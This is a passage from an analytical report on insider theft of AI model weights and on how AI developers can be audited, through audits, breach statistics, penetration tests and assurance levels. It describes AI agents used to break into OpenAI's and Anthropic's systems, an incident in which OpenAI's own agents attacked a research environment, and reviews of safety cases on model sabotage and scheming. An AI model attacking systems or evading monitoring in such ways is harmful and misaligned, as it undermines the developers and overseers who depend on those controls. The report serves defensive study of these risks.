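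In May 2026 X petitioned the FTC. According to the FTC (2026), which invited public comment, X argued that everyone responsible for the old failures had left and that the order imposed millions of dollars in needless costs. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that if the petition succeeded, any company could escape an order by changing its name. X has a point that a new owner can change a security culture completely, but that is also a reason for a fresh assessment, because the change could be for the worse.

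### How the cases compare with an AI developer

| | NSA review, 2016 | Twitter under the 2011 order | Facebook, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven of 40 measures, which the inspectors chose | The security programme that the order required | The privacy programme, as managers defined it |
| Access | Sites, systems, emails and privileged users | Largely interviews, according to Zatko | Not clear from the redacted version |
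| Independence | A government watchdog acting for Congress | Auditors whom Twitter hired | An accounting firm that Facebook hired |
| Question | Did the measures work, and did they reduce insider risk? | Did Twitter maintain an adequate security programme? | Did the programme meet managers' criteria? |

The NSA's controls are the closest to those that protect model weights, because an AI developer also has administrators, a two-person rule and a few people who are allowed to move very large files. Just after one of the worst leaks in its history, the NSA still let its number of privileged users grow, and a company under commercial pressure could easily do the same. If a developer announces that it has cut the number of employees who can read its weights from 200 to 80, a customer should ask for the dated list of the original 200 and a new count six months later, both of which an ordinary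 auditor could check.

The inspectors at the NSA could choose what to examine, but no legislature has sent an inspector into an AI developer with that right. Access would also be harder to arrange than at the NSA, which controlled three of the four sites itself, because many developers keep their weights on a cloud company's machines and someone would have to get permission to check the server racks there.

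Twitter's case is less useful for understanding the risk to model weights. Abouammo sold information about two people, which would fit in a short email, so a limit on how fast data can leave the network would never have caught it. His case is a useful guide to the risk to similarly small assets, such as a customer's conversations with a chatbot or a description of a training method. Zatko's account of engineers having access to everything on their first day also resembles what Reuters' sources said about OpenAI's shared code, though OpenAI says it keeps weights elsewhere.

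Facebook built its platform to let outside developers collect users' data, whereas AI developers with closed models try to keep their weights secret. Facebook's case is more comparable to the access these developers give to outsiders such as cloud hosts, data-labelling suppliers and evaluators. An auditor can confirm that each outsider has a contract and an approved account but still not learn what they do with their access. To avoid PwC's uncertain position, the auditor can also ask managers to sign a list of every access incident they knew of during the period, including any at suppliers, and then test the controls that failed.

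## Statistics on audits, breaches and the detection of insiders

The cases of the NSA, Twitter and Facebook attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they can't show whether audited organisations do better on average. Researchers have studied that question using the records of thousands of hospitals and listed companies. Their results suggest that audits help somewhat to prevent breaches in general, but do very little to prevent deliberate theft by insiders.

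### Certificates and breach rates

Some research on ISO/IEC 27001 certificates measures how investors react to them. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 public announcements and found a positive, statistically significant effect on share prices. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) looked for a similar effect from ISO/IEC 27001 and from Cyber Essentials, a British certificate. Investors could be right to welcome a certificate even if it prevents no thefts, because it may help a company win customers. Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 respondents about why they adopted the standard and what effects it had. Their answers are opinions about those effects and can't show how many incidents they would have had without the standard.

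*No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*, published by PECB, a company in the certification business, makes a bolder claim in its title. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence that certification prevents breaches, because few companies held the certificate. PECB puts the worldwide number at about 24,000 in 2014. If 1% of large companies were certified and certification made no difference, there would be an 82% chance that a list of the 20 largest breaches included no certified company.

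Four studies use breaches as the outcome, but none tests an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Two concern US hospitals. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) covers hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic health records, under a programme that also asked them to protect patients' data. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) covers the security technology that hospitals installed.

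The other two papers concern listed companies, which must report on their financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) compares those reports with known breaches. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) examines whether better financial audits make breaches less likely.

| Study | Sample | Method | Main result | Insider breaches |
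|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and Johnson | US hospitals, with and without attestation | Matched similar hospitals and compared changes over time | Fewer external breaches at first, with no further improvement the next year | Accidental ones rose, then fell; no link with malicious ones |
| Angst and colleagues | Over 5,000 US hospitals, 2005–2013 | Sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed | More security technology went with rising risk in one group only | Not separated |
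| Westland | 213 breaches at 184 listed US companies, 2005–2015 | Regressions and projections | An adverse auditor's report went with a projected 8.5% more breaches | Separated; 51 of 388 breaches in the wider dataset |
| Liu | 1,214 breaches at 524 listed US companies, compared with other listed companies | Compared clients of audit firms before and after a regulator first inspected the firm | 0.4 percentage points fewer breaches a year, a fall of about 20% | Slightly larger fall for breaches other than hacking |

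### Results for insiders

The hospital attestation study is the most relevant evidence on dishonest insiders. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious internal breaches, although attesting hospitals eventually had fewer accidental ones. This is consistent with compliance work correcting carelessness but doing little about people who misuse access they properly hold. The evidence is limited because hospitals made the attestation themselves, which is a weaker check than an outside audit. Malicious breaches are also uncommon, so a study can easily miss a modest effect.

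Westland gives a more hopeful figure in the paper's summary, with auditors making adverse decisions on controls in "around 33% of insider breaches". This seems to misdescribe a regression coefficient. The sample included only companies with breaches, and the coefficient linking an "effective" opinion to insider breaches is −0.32. That would mean a company with a good opinion was about 32 percentage points less likely to have had an insider breach rather than another kind, not that auditors had warned of a third of insider breaches. A share that high would be surprising anyway, because by 2009 auditors were giving adverse opinions in only about 2% of cases.

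The projected 8.5% increase in breaches after an adverse report is more useful, but small. It would raise a company's yearly chance of a breach from 2% to about 2.2%. Investors learned even less from managers' own reports. In earlier research cited by Westland, 90% of companies whose auditors found their controls ineffective had reported effective controls for the same period. Westland found the same pattern in the newer data. That is a good reason to use outside auditors, even if their opinions predict breaches poorly.

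Liu's study has the best design for testing whether auditing causes the improvement. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, began inspecting different audit firms at different times. After a firm's first inspection, its clients had fewer breaches than the clients of firms not yet inspected. Because the clients did not choose the timing, this difference is less likely to arise from careful companies hiring better auditors. But the result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Breaches other than hacking fell more, but this is hard to interpret because they include lost laptops and misdirected files as well as deliberate theft.

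Auditors may also learn from a breach at one client. Liu found that after one client suffered a breach, the auditor's other clients had fewer breaches. Auditors interviewed for *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) also said they became more attentive to security risks at other clients after a breach. Auditors can only learn this way from incidents that somebody discovers, so they may learn nothing about quiet copying by a trusted researcher.

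### Security on paper

Companies can also buy security technology without making much use of it. Angst and colleagues counted up to ten kinds of security technology at each hospital, such as encryption and intrusion detection. They found that hospitals with more kinds had more breaches, the opposite of what they expected. Their explanation was that some hospitals adopt technology "substantively", building it into daily work, while others adopt it "symbolically", for show.

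No records showed which hospitals did which, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort them into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time. In the group they labelled symbolic, the risk grew faster at hospitals with more security technology. In the other group, the risk levelled off after 2006. By 2013, the estimated chance of a breach that year was about 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. Only 2% of all hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013, so the symbolic group must have been small.

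The model formed the groups from the breaches themselves, so the gap between the groups is not independent evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches. The researchers based the "symbolic" label on the kinds of hospital in each group. Small, old and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, as the researchers had predicted. Teaching hospitals were less likely to be in it, which they had not predicted. Nobody visited the hospitals to see how staff used the technology. Symbolic adoption is still a plausible explanation, and it would apply equally to a manager who approves 400 accounts in two minutes. An auditor who counts security products would miss the difference between symbolic adoption and real use.

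### Selection and reporting bias

Comparisons of audited and unaudited organisations can mislead in either direction. Companies that already take security seriously may be more likely to seek certificates, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Similarly, Liu notes that large companies build strong controls and also hire large audit firms, so the audit firm may get credit for the controls. But large companies also have more people who could steal something, and Westland found that companies with more employees had more insider breaches. If those companies also buy more audits, a simple comparison could make audits look harmful. Companies that seek certificates because they have just had a breach would skew the comparison in the same way.

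Better monitoring creates another problem, because researchers can count only the breaches that somebody discovers and reports:

P(recorded breach) = P(breach) × P(discovery, given a breach) × P(report, given discovery)

Suppose an audit leads a company to improve its logs. Breaches fall by 20%, but the share the company discovers rises from 25% to 40%. If it reports the same share of its discoveries as before, its recorded breaches increase by 28%, and the audit appears to have made security worse. The rise in accidental breaches at newly attesting hospitals could reflect better detection or staff struggling with unfamiliar systems, and the published counts don't distinguish the two.

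Westland cites industry estimates that the public learns of only 3% to 30% of breaches. Liu partly addressed this underreporting by checking the descriptive results against consumers' identity-theft complaints to the FTC, which a company can't easily hide. There is no similar check for stolen model weights, because the theft doesn't leave consumers with fraudulent charges to report.

The number of breached hospitals also depends on how breaches are counted. Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a parent company against every hospital in its group, reasoning that most groups share a patient database. They found that 515 hospitals had a breach between 2005 and 2010. Other researchers who used the same databases but did not count this way found 234. The first method may be right for a shared database, but it can count a breach by one dishonest employee as a breach at dozens of hospitals.

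### How organisations discover dishonest insiders

Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases of occupational fraud from the people who investigated them. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. External audits exposed no more than about 3%, although 83% of the victims had outside auditors for their financial statements.

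External audits may be more useful against fraud than these figures suggest, because the figures include only frauds that took place and came to light and leave out any that an audit prevented. Financial auditors also look for errors large enough to matter to the accounts, and half of the frauds cost $104,000 or less. Even so, a company can't rely on an annual audit to discover a dishonest employee, because audits seldom do.

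External audits were also slow. The frauds they found had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 months for those exposed by tips, seven for automated transaction monitoring and six for surveillance. Some of this difference may arise because the methods differ in the kinds of fraud they catch.

According to ACFE, frauds at organisations that used surprise audits typically lasted eight months and cost $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 elsewhere. This might be because dishonest employees can't prepare for an unannounced audit. However, 52% of organisations with at least 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also more likely to have each of the other controls in the survey, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of surprise.

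Employees supplied 55% of the tips, which suggests that an audit of insider risk should check whether staff and contractors know how to report a concern and trust the process. ACFE also promotes fraud training, and states that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. Its evidence is that 71% of employees who gave such tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so about 67% of the tips would probably have come from trained staff even if training had no effect. The apparent benefit is therefore much smaller than ACFE claims.

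Background checks would have identified few of the offenders. Employers had run these checks on 64% of them before hiring, and 88% of the checks found nothing worrying.

Investigators blamed a lack of internal controls for 33% of frauds and the override of existing controls for another 19%. The total of 52% is higher than the 40% of risk that the earlier calculation assumed was due to control failures, but it may overstate their role. The survey asked for the main weakness behind each fraud, and the published answers include no category for an employee who got past sound controls. Some investigators may have named a weakness only because the fraud succeeded.

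### Why fraud is an imperfect guide to theft of weights

A typical fraud in ACFE's data lasted a year, which gives colleagues many chances to notice it, but an employee might copy a model's weights only once. Outsiders also help to expose fraud, because a customer may notice a false bill and a supplier may resent paying a bribe. Customers supplied 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%, but neither would normally see an engineer copy a file. The share of weight thefts exposed by tips could therefore be well below the 43% for fraud.

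ACFE defines occupational fraud as the use of a job for personal enrichment, which excludes a leaker who acts from conscience and an employee threatened by a foreign government. A colleague might notice a fraudster's expensive new car, but a leaker or a threatened employee may show no change in spending. However, software can more easily watch a few storage systems for unusual copying than judge whether thousands of invoices are genuine. Monitoring might therefore catch a larger share of weight thefts than of frauds, if it covers every copy of the weights.

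The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University studies insider theft of intellectual property, which is closer to the risk at AI companies than false invoices are. Its case studies can help a company learn how such thefts happen and which warning signs to look for. But they cover only known thefts, so they can't be used to estimate how many employees showed the same signs and stole nothing.

### Surveys of insider incidents and costs

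Security companies often publish surveys that estimate the number of insider incidents or their average cost. These surveys deserve little weight as estimates of risk. The companies sell security products, so they benefit from alarming results, and they also choose the questions. Managers who have recently dealt with an incident may be more willing to answer, and respondents may have to guess losses that their companies never calculated.

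Even a professional association can produce a doubtful total this way. Investigators surveyed by ACFE estimated that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, and ACFE applied this percentage to the world's economic output to get more than $5.5 trillion. Losses in its 2,402 actual cases came to about $3.4 billion. The sample certainly misses most frauds, but the $5.5 trillion figure depends on the investigators' opinion. The calculation also treats economic output as revenue, although output excludes much of what companies sell to one another.

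Average costs are a poor guide to the cost of a typical incident. The average loss in the fraud cases was $1,457,000, about 14 times the median, because a few very large frauds raise the average. In a survey of only a few hundred incidents, one case could make the following year's average very different.

Many surveys also count both mistakes and theft as insider incidents. In US health data from 2015 to 2020, *Human Factors in Electronic Health Records Cybersecurity Breach* found that unintentional insider breaches exposed on average more than twice as many records as malicious breaches, a group that included outside attacks. This is a reason to take mistakes seriously when protecting patients' privacy, but it has little bearing on model weights, where the theft of a single file could be the worst incident in a company's history.

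### The missing base rate

No public dataset measures how often insiders steal from AI developers, whether or not those developers have had a particular audit. The 5% annual risk in the earlier examples was an assumption, and the hospital and fraud figures do not provide a measured rate to replace it.

An absence of discovered thefts would not show that the risk is low either. Suppose 20 developers each go three years without discovering a theft of weights by an insider. If they would have discovered every theft, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk per developer is about 4.9%, based on 60 company-years. If they would have discovered only one theft in five, it is about 24%.

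Measuring the effect of an audit would take far more data. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of company-years needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the annual risks without and with the audit. If the audit cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, each group needs about 6,700 company-years. Twenty developers, half of them audited, would need more than 600 years to provide that many. If the audit halves the risk, they would still need about 90 years. Researchers therefore can't expect to settle the question by counting thefts at the leading developers.

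Frequent events would provide more evidence than rare ones. Developers could give an independent body a monthly count of everyone who can copy model weights, including contractors and cloud staff, and a record of every improper transfer or near miss. Each record would include how the company discovered the event and how long that took. The body would also need the scope and exceptions of each audit, so that it didn't treat an audit of a chatbot service as evidence that a research cluster is protected. California's reporting duty is too narrow to produce such a record.

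The independent body could address selection bias by drawing lots to decide which developers get a more demanding audit first, then comparing them with those still waiting. It could also run the same search of past logs at every company before and after the audit, so that better monitoring wouldn't be mistaken for worse behaviour. Researchers could measure within a few years whether unexplained copies or forgotten permissions had fallen, though a fall would not prove that fewer insiders steal weights.

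## Adversarial tests and audits with deeper access

Researchers would need decades of theft records to learn whether audits keep insiders from stealing model weights, but a company can learn something about its own defences in a few weeks by paying people to attempt a theft. These testers try to take the weights, or a stand-in for them, within limits the company has agreed to, rather than check whether employees followed the rules for handling the weights.

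### Tests from outside and from an employee's account

Most penetration tests start from outside the company, so the testers learn most about its defences against outsiders. The company and the testers first agree on the target, the dates, and any systems or methods that are off limits, so that the testers don't interrupt a service or read customers' data. The testers then look for a way in and see how much they can reach. Their report describes the weaknesses they used and what they reached, and a careful company has them return to check the repairs.

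An insider simulation starts from an ordinary employee's account. The company might give the tester the laptop, badge and permissions of a newly hired product engineer, and the tester finds out what that employee could reach and take. To avoid putting the real weights at risk, the company can store a dummy file of the same size under the same permissions. If the tester gets the dummy onto an outside computer, a thief could have done the same with the real file.

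The exercise also measures how security staff respond, so only a few managers should know about it beforehand. Staff who expected it would watch more closely than usual.

| Result | What the company learns |
|---|---|
| The tester copies the file and nobody notices | An ordinary account is enough to steal the weights undetected |
| The tester copies the file and staff notice later | The company could investigate a theft but not prevent it |
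| A control stops the tester and staff notice | The defences worked against this attempt |
| A control stops the tester and nobody notices | A real insider could keep trying |

The last result reveals a weakness, though it is easy to mistake for a success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and nobody reacts to the failures, an employee who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

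The company also has to decide how to treat employees the tester deceived. Punishing an employee who approved a false request might make others more careful, but it might also teach them to hide their mistakes from the security team.

### What a success or a failure proves

When a tester copies the dummy file, the company knows that at least one route to the weights exists. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the tester may have missed a route. Let W mean that a usable route exists, and let d be the chance that this tester finds one if it does:

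P(W after a failure) = P(W) × (1 − d) / [P(W) × (1 − d) + 1 − P(W)]

A company might initially think there is a 50% chance that a route around its access controls exists. If a tester with a 60% chance of finding such a route fails, the estimate falls to about 29%. If the tester has only a 20% chance, perhaps because the company allowed three days and excluded its suppliers' software, the estimate falls only to about 44%. A company that reports a failed attack should therefore state who the testers were, how long they had and what they were not allowed to try.

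Testers are imperfect substitutes for dishonest employees. An insider may have spent years learning which alarms nobody checks and which manager approves every request. But a tester doesn't risk prison and may try things that would frighten off most employees. A successful test shows that a theft is possible, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

### Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code

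Two security start-ups got into leading AI developers' systems in 2026. Hacktron AI began its attack on OpenAI on 23 July, when its researchers found a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum. They asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 for vetted security specialists to write code that would exploit the flaw, but the model failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found a way to exploit the flaw, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. If the researchers had stopped testing on the first evening, their result would have been out of date within a day.

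The forum server held tokens, strings of characters that keep a user logged in. To the researchers' surprise, these also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. The researchers could use ChatGPT to read files in the company's main code repository. They proposed a change to a documentation file to prove they had got in, and say they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. The change was not accepted.

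OpenAI thanked the researchers, cancelled the affected tokens and restricted what forum tokens could do. Its own review found only "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. That could be consistent with the researchers' account, which describes what they could have read rather than what they did read. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that a wider security audit, prompted by this and another incident, had found "a number of serious issues", which the company fixed.

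OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 under its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* reports that the attack was part of a two-month project by three researchers that cost less than $3,000 in AI use. The forum was outside the programme's official scope, according to The Free Press Journal's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, so a tester who kept to that scope would not have found this route.

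The second half of the attack is more informative about insider risk than the first, because a dishonest employee would already have the access the researchers gained by taking over an employee's account. From that account, the researchers could read the shared code through ChatGPT, which supports what insiders told Reuters about how widely staff could read OpenAI's code. The attack doesn't show that an employee could copy model weights, which the repository isn't thought to contain. Because the researchers stopped early, it also doesn't show how much code they could have taken before somebody noticed.

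### Cathedral's access to Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral Systems, founded by former staff of the Trump administration's cost-cutting office DOGE, tested Anthropic under a similar programme and reported its findings in early October. Its researchers spent several days trying to get into Anthropic's own software before turning to business tools from other suppliers, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. AI agents then got in through those tools and reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models.

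Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said that Cathedral did not get source code or model weights, and that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic closed the access the same day. The partial detection counts in Anthropic's favour, but an insider exercise would also need to establish what the monitoring missed.

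The two companies disagree about how serious the episode was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, and he thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

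Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic's assurances about code and weights don't contradict Cathedral's claim that it accessed employees' messages, which can also reveal training methods.

Anthropic restored the affected services only after their suppliers confirmed they had closed the gaps. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that the better measure of a repair is independent verification that the routes are closed. An auditor could provide that verification by having a different team repeat the attack.

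### Whether the certificates were current

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, so the attack began just over three weeks after the audited period ended. On 28 July, days after the attack, OpenAI listed ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, but not the forum, as in scope for both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Anthropic doesn't publish its audit dates, but its Texas certification was valid at the time. That certification described a production environment, but Cathedral reached sales, personnel and IT systems.

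The break-ins therefore don't prove that any auditor made a mistake. OpenAI's auditor could have examined how the company approved employees' access to ChatGPT without trying to use a forum token there. The flaw was in a connection between a system on the published list and one that wasn't. OpenAI may also have introduced the flaw in July, after the audited year ended.

Both intrusions succeeded despite current certificates, and a customer who assumed those certificates covered the whole company would have been wrong. But two successful attacks can't show whether certified companies are easier or harder to break into than others, because nobody has published a comparable set of failed attempts.

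### Insider tests in nuclear security

Nuclear operators have long had to consider that a worker with a valid pass might steal material or damage a reactor. They use performance tests to check whether their defences work. A tester might try to carry a small radioactive source past an exit detector, or enter a storage area without the second person the rules require. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stages mock attacks at nuclear power plants at least once every three years, and plants must be able to resist attackers who have help from inside.

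The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance describes insiders by their access, authority and knowledge. This is a better basis for designing a test than Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders, which depends on access alone. An AI developer could run one exercise with a researcher's permissions, another in which a senior manager orders an exception, and a third in which the tester starts with an experienced engineer's knowledge of how the alarms work.

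In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw ten lessons from past failures. They warn organisations not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve them, that colleagues will interpret warning signs correctly, or that insiders always act alone. In one of their cases, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. Tests of two-party authorisation should therefore sometimes include two testers who collude.

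Two further lessons are that insiders may know the security measures well enough to get around them, and that staff don't always follow the rules. Both are reasons to test what people do on an ordinary working day. The same problems can undermine the tests. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the mock attacks before a test, which made the results unreliable.

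AI developers can adopt the nuclear industry's testing methods more easily than they can apply its results. Nuclear operators can weigh and count their material, so they may discover a theft even if every alarm failed. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so testing whether logs and alarms would detect the copying is more important for AI developers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

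Even a well-designed attack covers only some routes into a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence a wider audit can justify. The levels apply to all of a developer's safety and security claims, including those about protection against insiders.

| Level and usual length | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
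|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents; key staff; written statements by the company | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate: months | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; basic failures of security controls | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
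| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misstatements | Deception that uses compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; physical inspections at short notice; several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

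Auditors take less on trust at each higher level. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's formal statements, so a company could hide a second store of model weights by leaving it out of the documents. AAL-2 auditors gather most of their evidence directly. But they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could examine the main store thoroughly and never learn of the second.

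AAL-3 auditors can look anywhere, which makes a second store much harder to hide. But they assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A company that tampered with the monitoring could still mislead them. At AAL-4, auditors also try to defeat the verification equipment, test samples of hardware for tampering, and have separate teams check the same claims independently.

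Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They also concede that no system of verification offers absolute guarantees, so "rule out" more accurately means that successful deception would require a method unknown even to well-funded specialists.

An employee can also deceive an honest company. If an administrator has altered the logs, managers may unknowingly give the auditor false records, which could go undetected in an AAL-2 audit. The tamper-evident logs at AAL-4 would help against both that administrator and dishonest managers. AAL-4 would also include rewards for whistleblowers who report theft.

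In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if the industry standardised its methods and invested in protecting developers' secrets during audits. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. If major investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both dates were uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

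An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. Even $1 million is small compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Cost is a smaller problem at the upper levels than technology, because much of what those audits need, such as reliable records of what every chip has been doing, isn't ready.

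### METR's review as an example of AAL-1

METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work best fits AAL-1. METR examined claims about one model, using nonpublic material that Anthropic provided. It did not have the authority to choose which parts of the company to examine, which an AAL-3 auditor would need. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists five authors for the review, and two of their names match those of METR staff who also worked on the proposal for assurance levels.

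METR could judge both Anthropic's evidence and its paperwork, but had to trust the company about matters METR could not inspect. Like Anthropic's report, the review largely left out theft by employees.

To reach AAL-2 on access to weights, METR or another auditor would have to spend months gathering its own evidence. It could choose which storage systems to examine, interview the people who approve copies, and compare what they say with the logs. An insider simulation would also show whether the controls stop someone who tries to get past them.

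### Internal auditors, automated checks and resident evaluators

Internal auditors can do much of this work. They are employees who examine the company's controls, ideally reporting to the board and not to the managers they examine. They know the systems, can return every month, and can arrive unannounced without negotiating a contract. In ACFE's fraud data, internal audits exposed at least five times as many cases as external audits. But internal auditors depend on the company for their careers, so they may hesitate to test whether the chief executive could take the model weights. An outside auditor can check whether they have ever run that test and what the board did with the result.

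Automated checks are better suited to faults that appear and disappear between audits. OpenAI uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions, configuration errors and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Such a search might have found the connection between the forum's tokens and ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on an attack by the company's own agents in July, also describes plans for regular automated security tests of its research systems. The search software itself needs close supervision, because someone could use a program that can read every permission in the company to plan a theft.

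Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors might examine a company's security culture once or twice a year, review access after a major release, and use software to monitor settings continuously. An audit's conclusions would also lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held. For example, an auditor might state that a finding about the security of model weights is valid only while no more than 60 people can request a copy of them. If the number reached 61, customers would know they needed a new assessment.

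Resident evaluators work inside the company for months or years but answer to someone else. US regulators have long kept examiners on site at the largest banks, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A resident can attend the meeting where managers decide to suspend a control, while an annual auditor may learn of that decision only if somebody wrote it down. But over time, residents may come to see the company's problems as its managers do, or hope for a job there. Rotating them reduces this danger but loses some of what they have learned.

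An AI developer would benefit from combining these methods. Software could report every new permission, internal auditors could investigate any unusual ones, and an outside team could periodically try to steal the dummy file. A resident evaluator would be most useful for checking that managers don't quietly narrow the other tests.

### When auditors become insiders

Every auditor with access to sensitive systems is another person who could steal from them or whose account a thief could use. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) take this objection to deeper access seriously in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their study for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google supported the project and, like other developers, has an interest in limiting what outsiders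 see.

The RUSI study identifies seven security risks from outside evaluation, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and "access persistence", which seems to mean access that lasts longer than the evaluation needs. These are familiar insider problems. An evaluator whose account stays open after the contract ends is much like the researcher in the leaver test whose storage key worked for 49 days. The risk to evaluators is real, since outside attackers have already obtained a METR key for running public models.

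RUSI's three levels of access are useful for judging how much access an auditor needs. At the first level, an evaluator can send a model questions and read its answers. At the second, the evaluator gets partial information about the model's internal workings and may be able to adjust the model through further training. The third includes full access to the weights. Hurel and colleagues explain that deeper access allows more rigorous evaluation but carries greater security risk.

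An auditor of access controls can avoid much of that trade-off. They can check who is able to copy a model's weights by using the permission lists, the logs and a dummy file, without examining the weights themselves, as a study of the model's reasoning might require. The lists and logs are still sensitive, since they could show an attacker which controls are weak. The auditor could read them at the developer's offices, on a company device that can't send files elsewhere.

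A rough calculation suggests that the objection is strongest when auditors have permanent access and are much riskier than employees. In the earlier invented example, authorised people accounted for 3 percentage points of a company's annual theft risk. If 50 employees share that risk equally, five auditors with the same access for a month add about 0.025 points. In another of the examples, preparing for an audit reduced the risk by 1 point, far more than these auditors would add. Even if spies made each auditor ten times as risky as an employee, the month would add only 0.25 points. But if five auditors at that higher risk stayed permanently, they would add 3 points a year, which is more than the reduction from the audit.

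Developers should give auditors narrow access for short periods and treat them as insiders while they have it. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls on established principles such as least privilege, time-bound access and sharing only the information a task needs. They assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. A developer could also divide the work so that no single auditor sees both the storage layout and the list of weaknesses.

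Too much supervision creates a different problem. If the company watches everything the auditors do, a dishonest employee on the security team may learn which logs they plan to inspect and alter those first. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that protect the developer's secrets without letting the developer observe the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such technology from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in production. Until it works at full scale, an independent third party could record the auditors' activity and give the company the record after the tests end.

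A developer could also use the danger of leaks as an excuse to refuse an awkward inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company denies access without adequate justification, with arbitration if they disagree. A company can easily justify not letting an auditor copy its weights, but it would have a much harder time justifying a refusal to let the auditor try to copy a dummy file.
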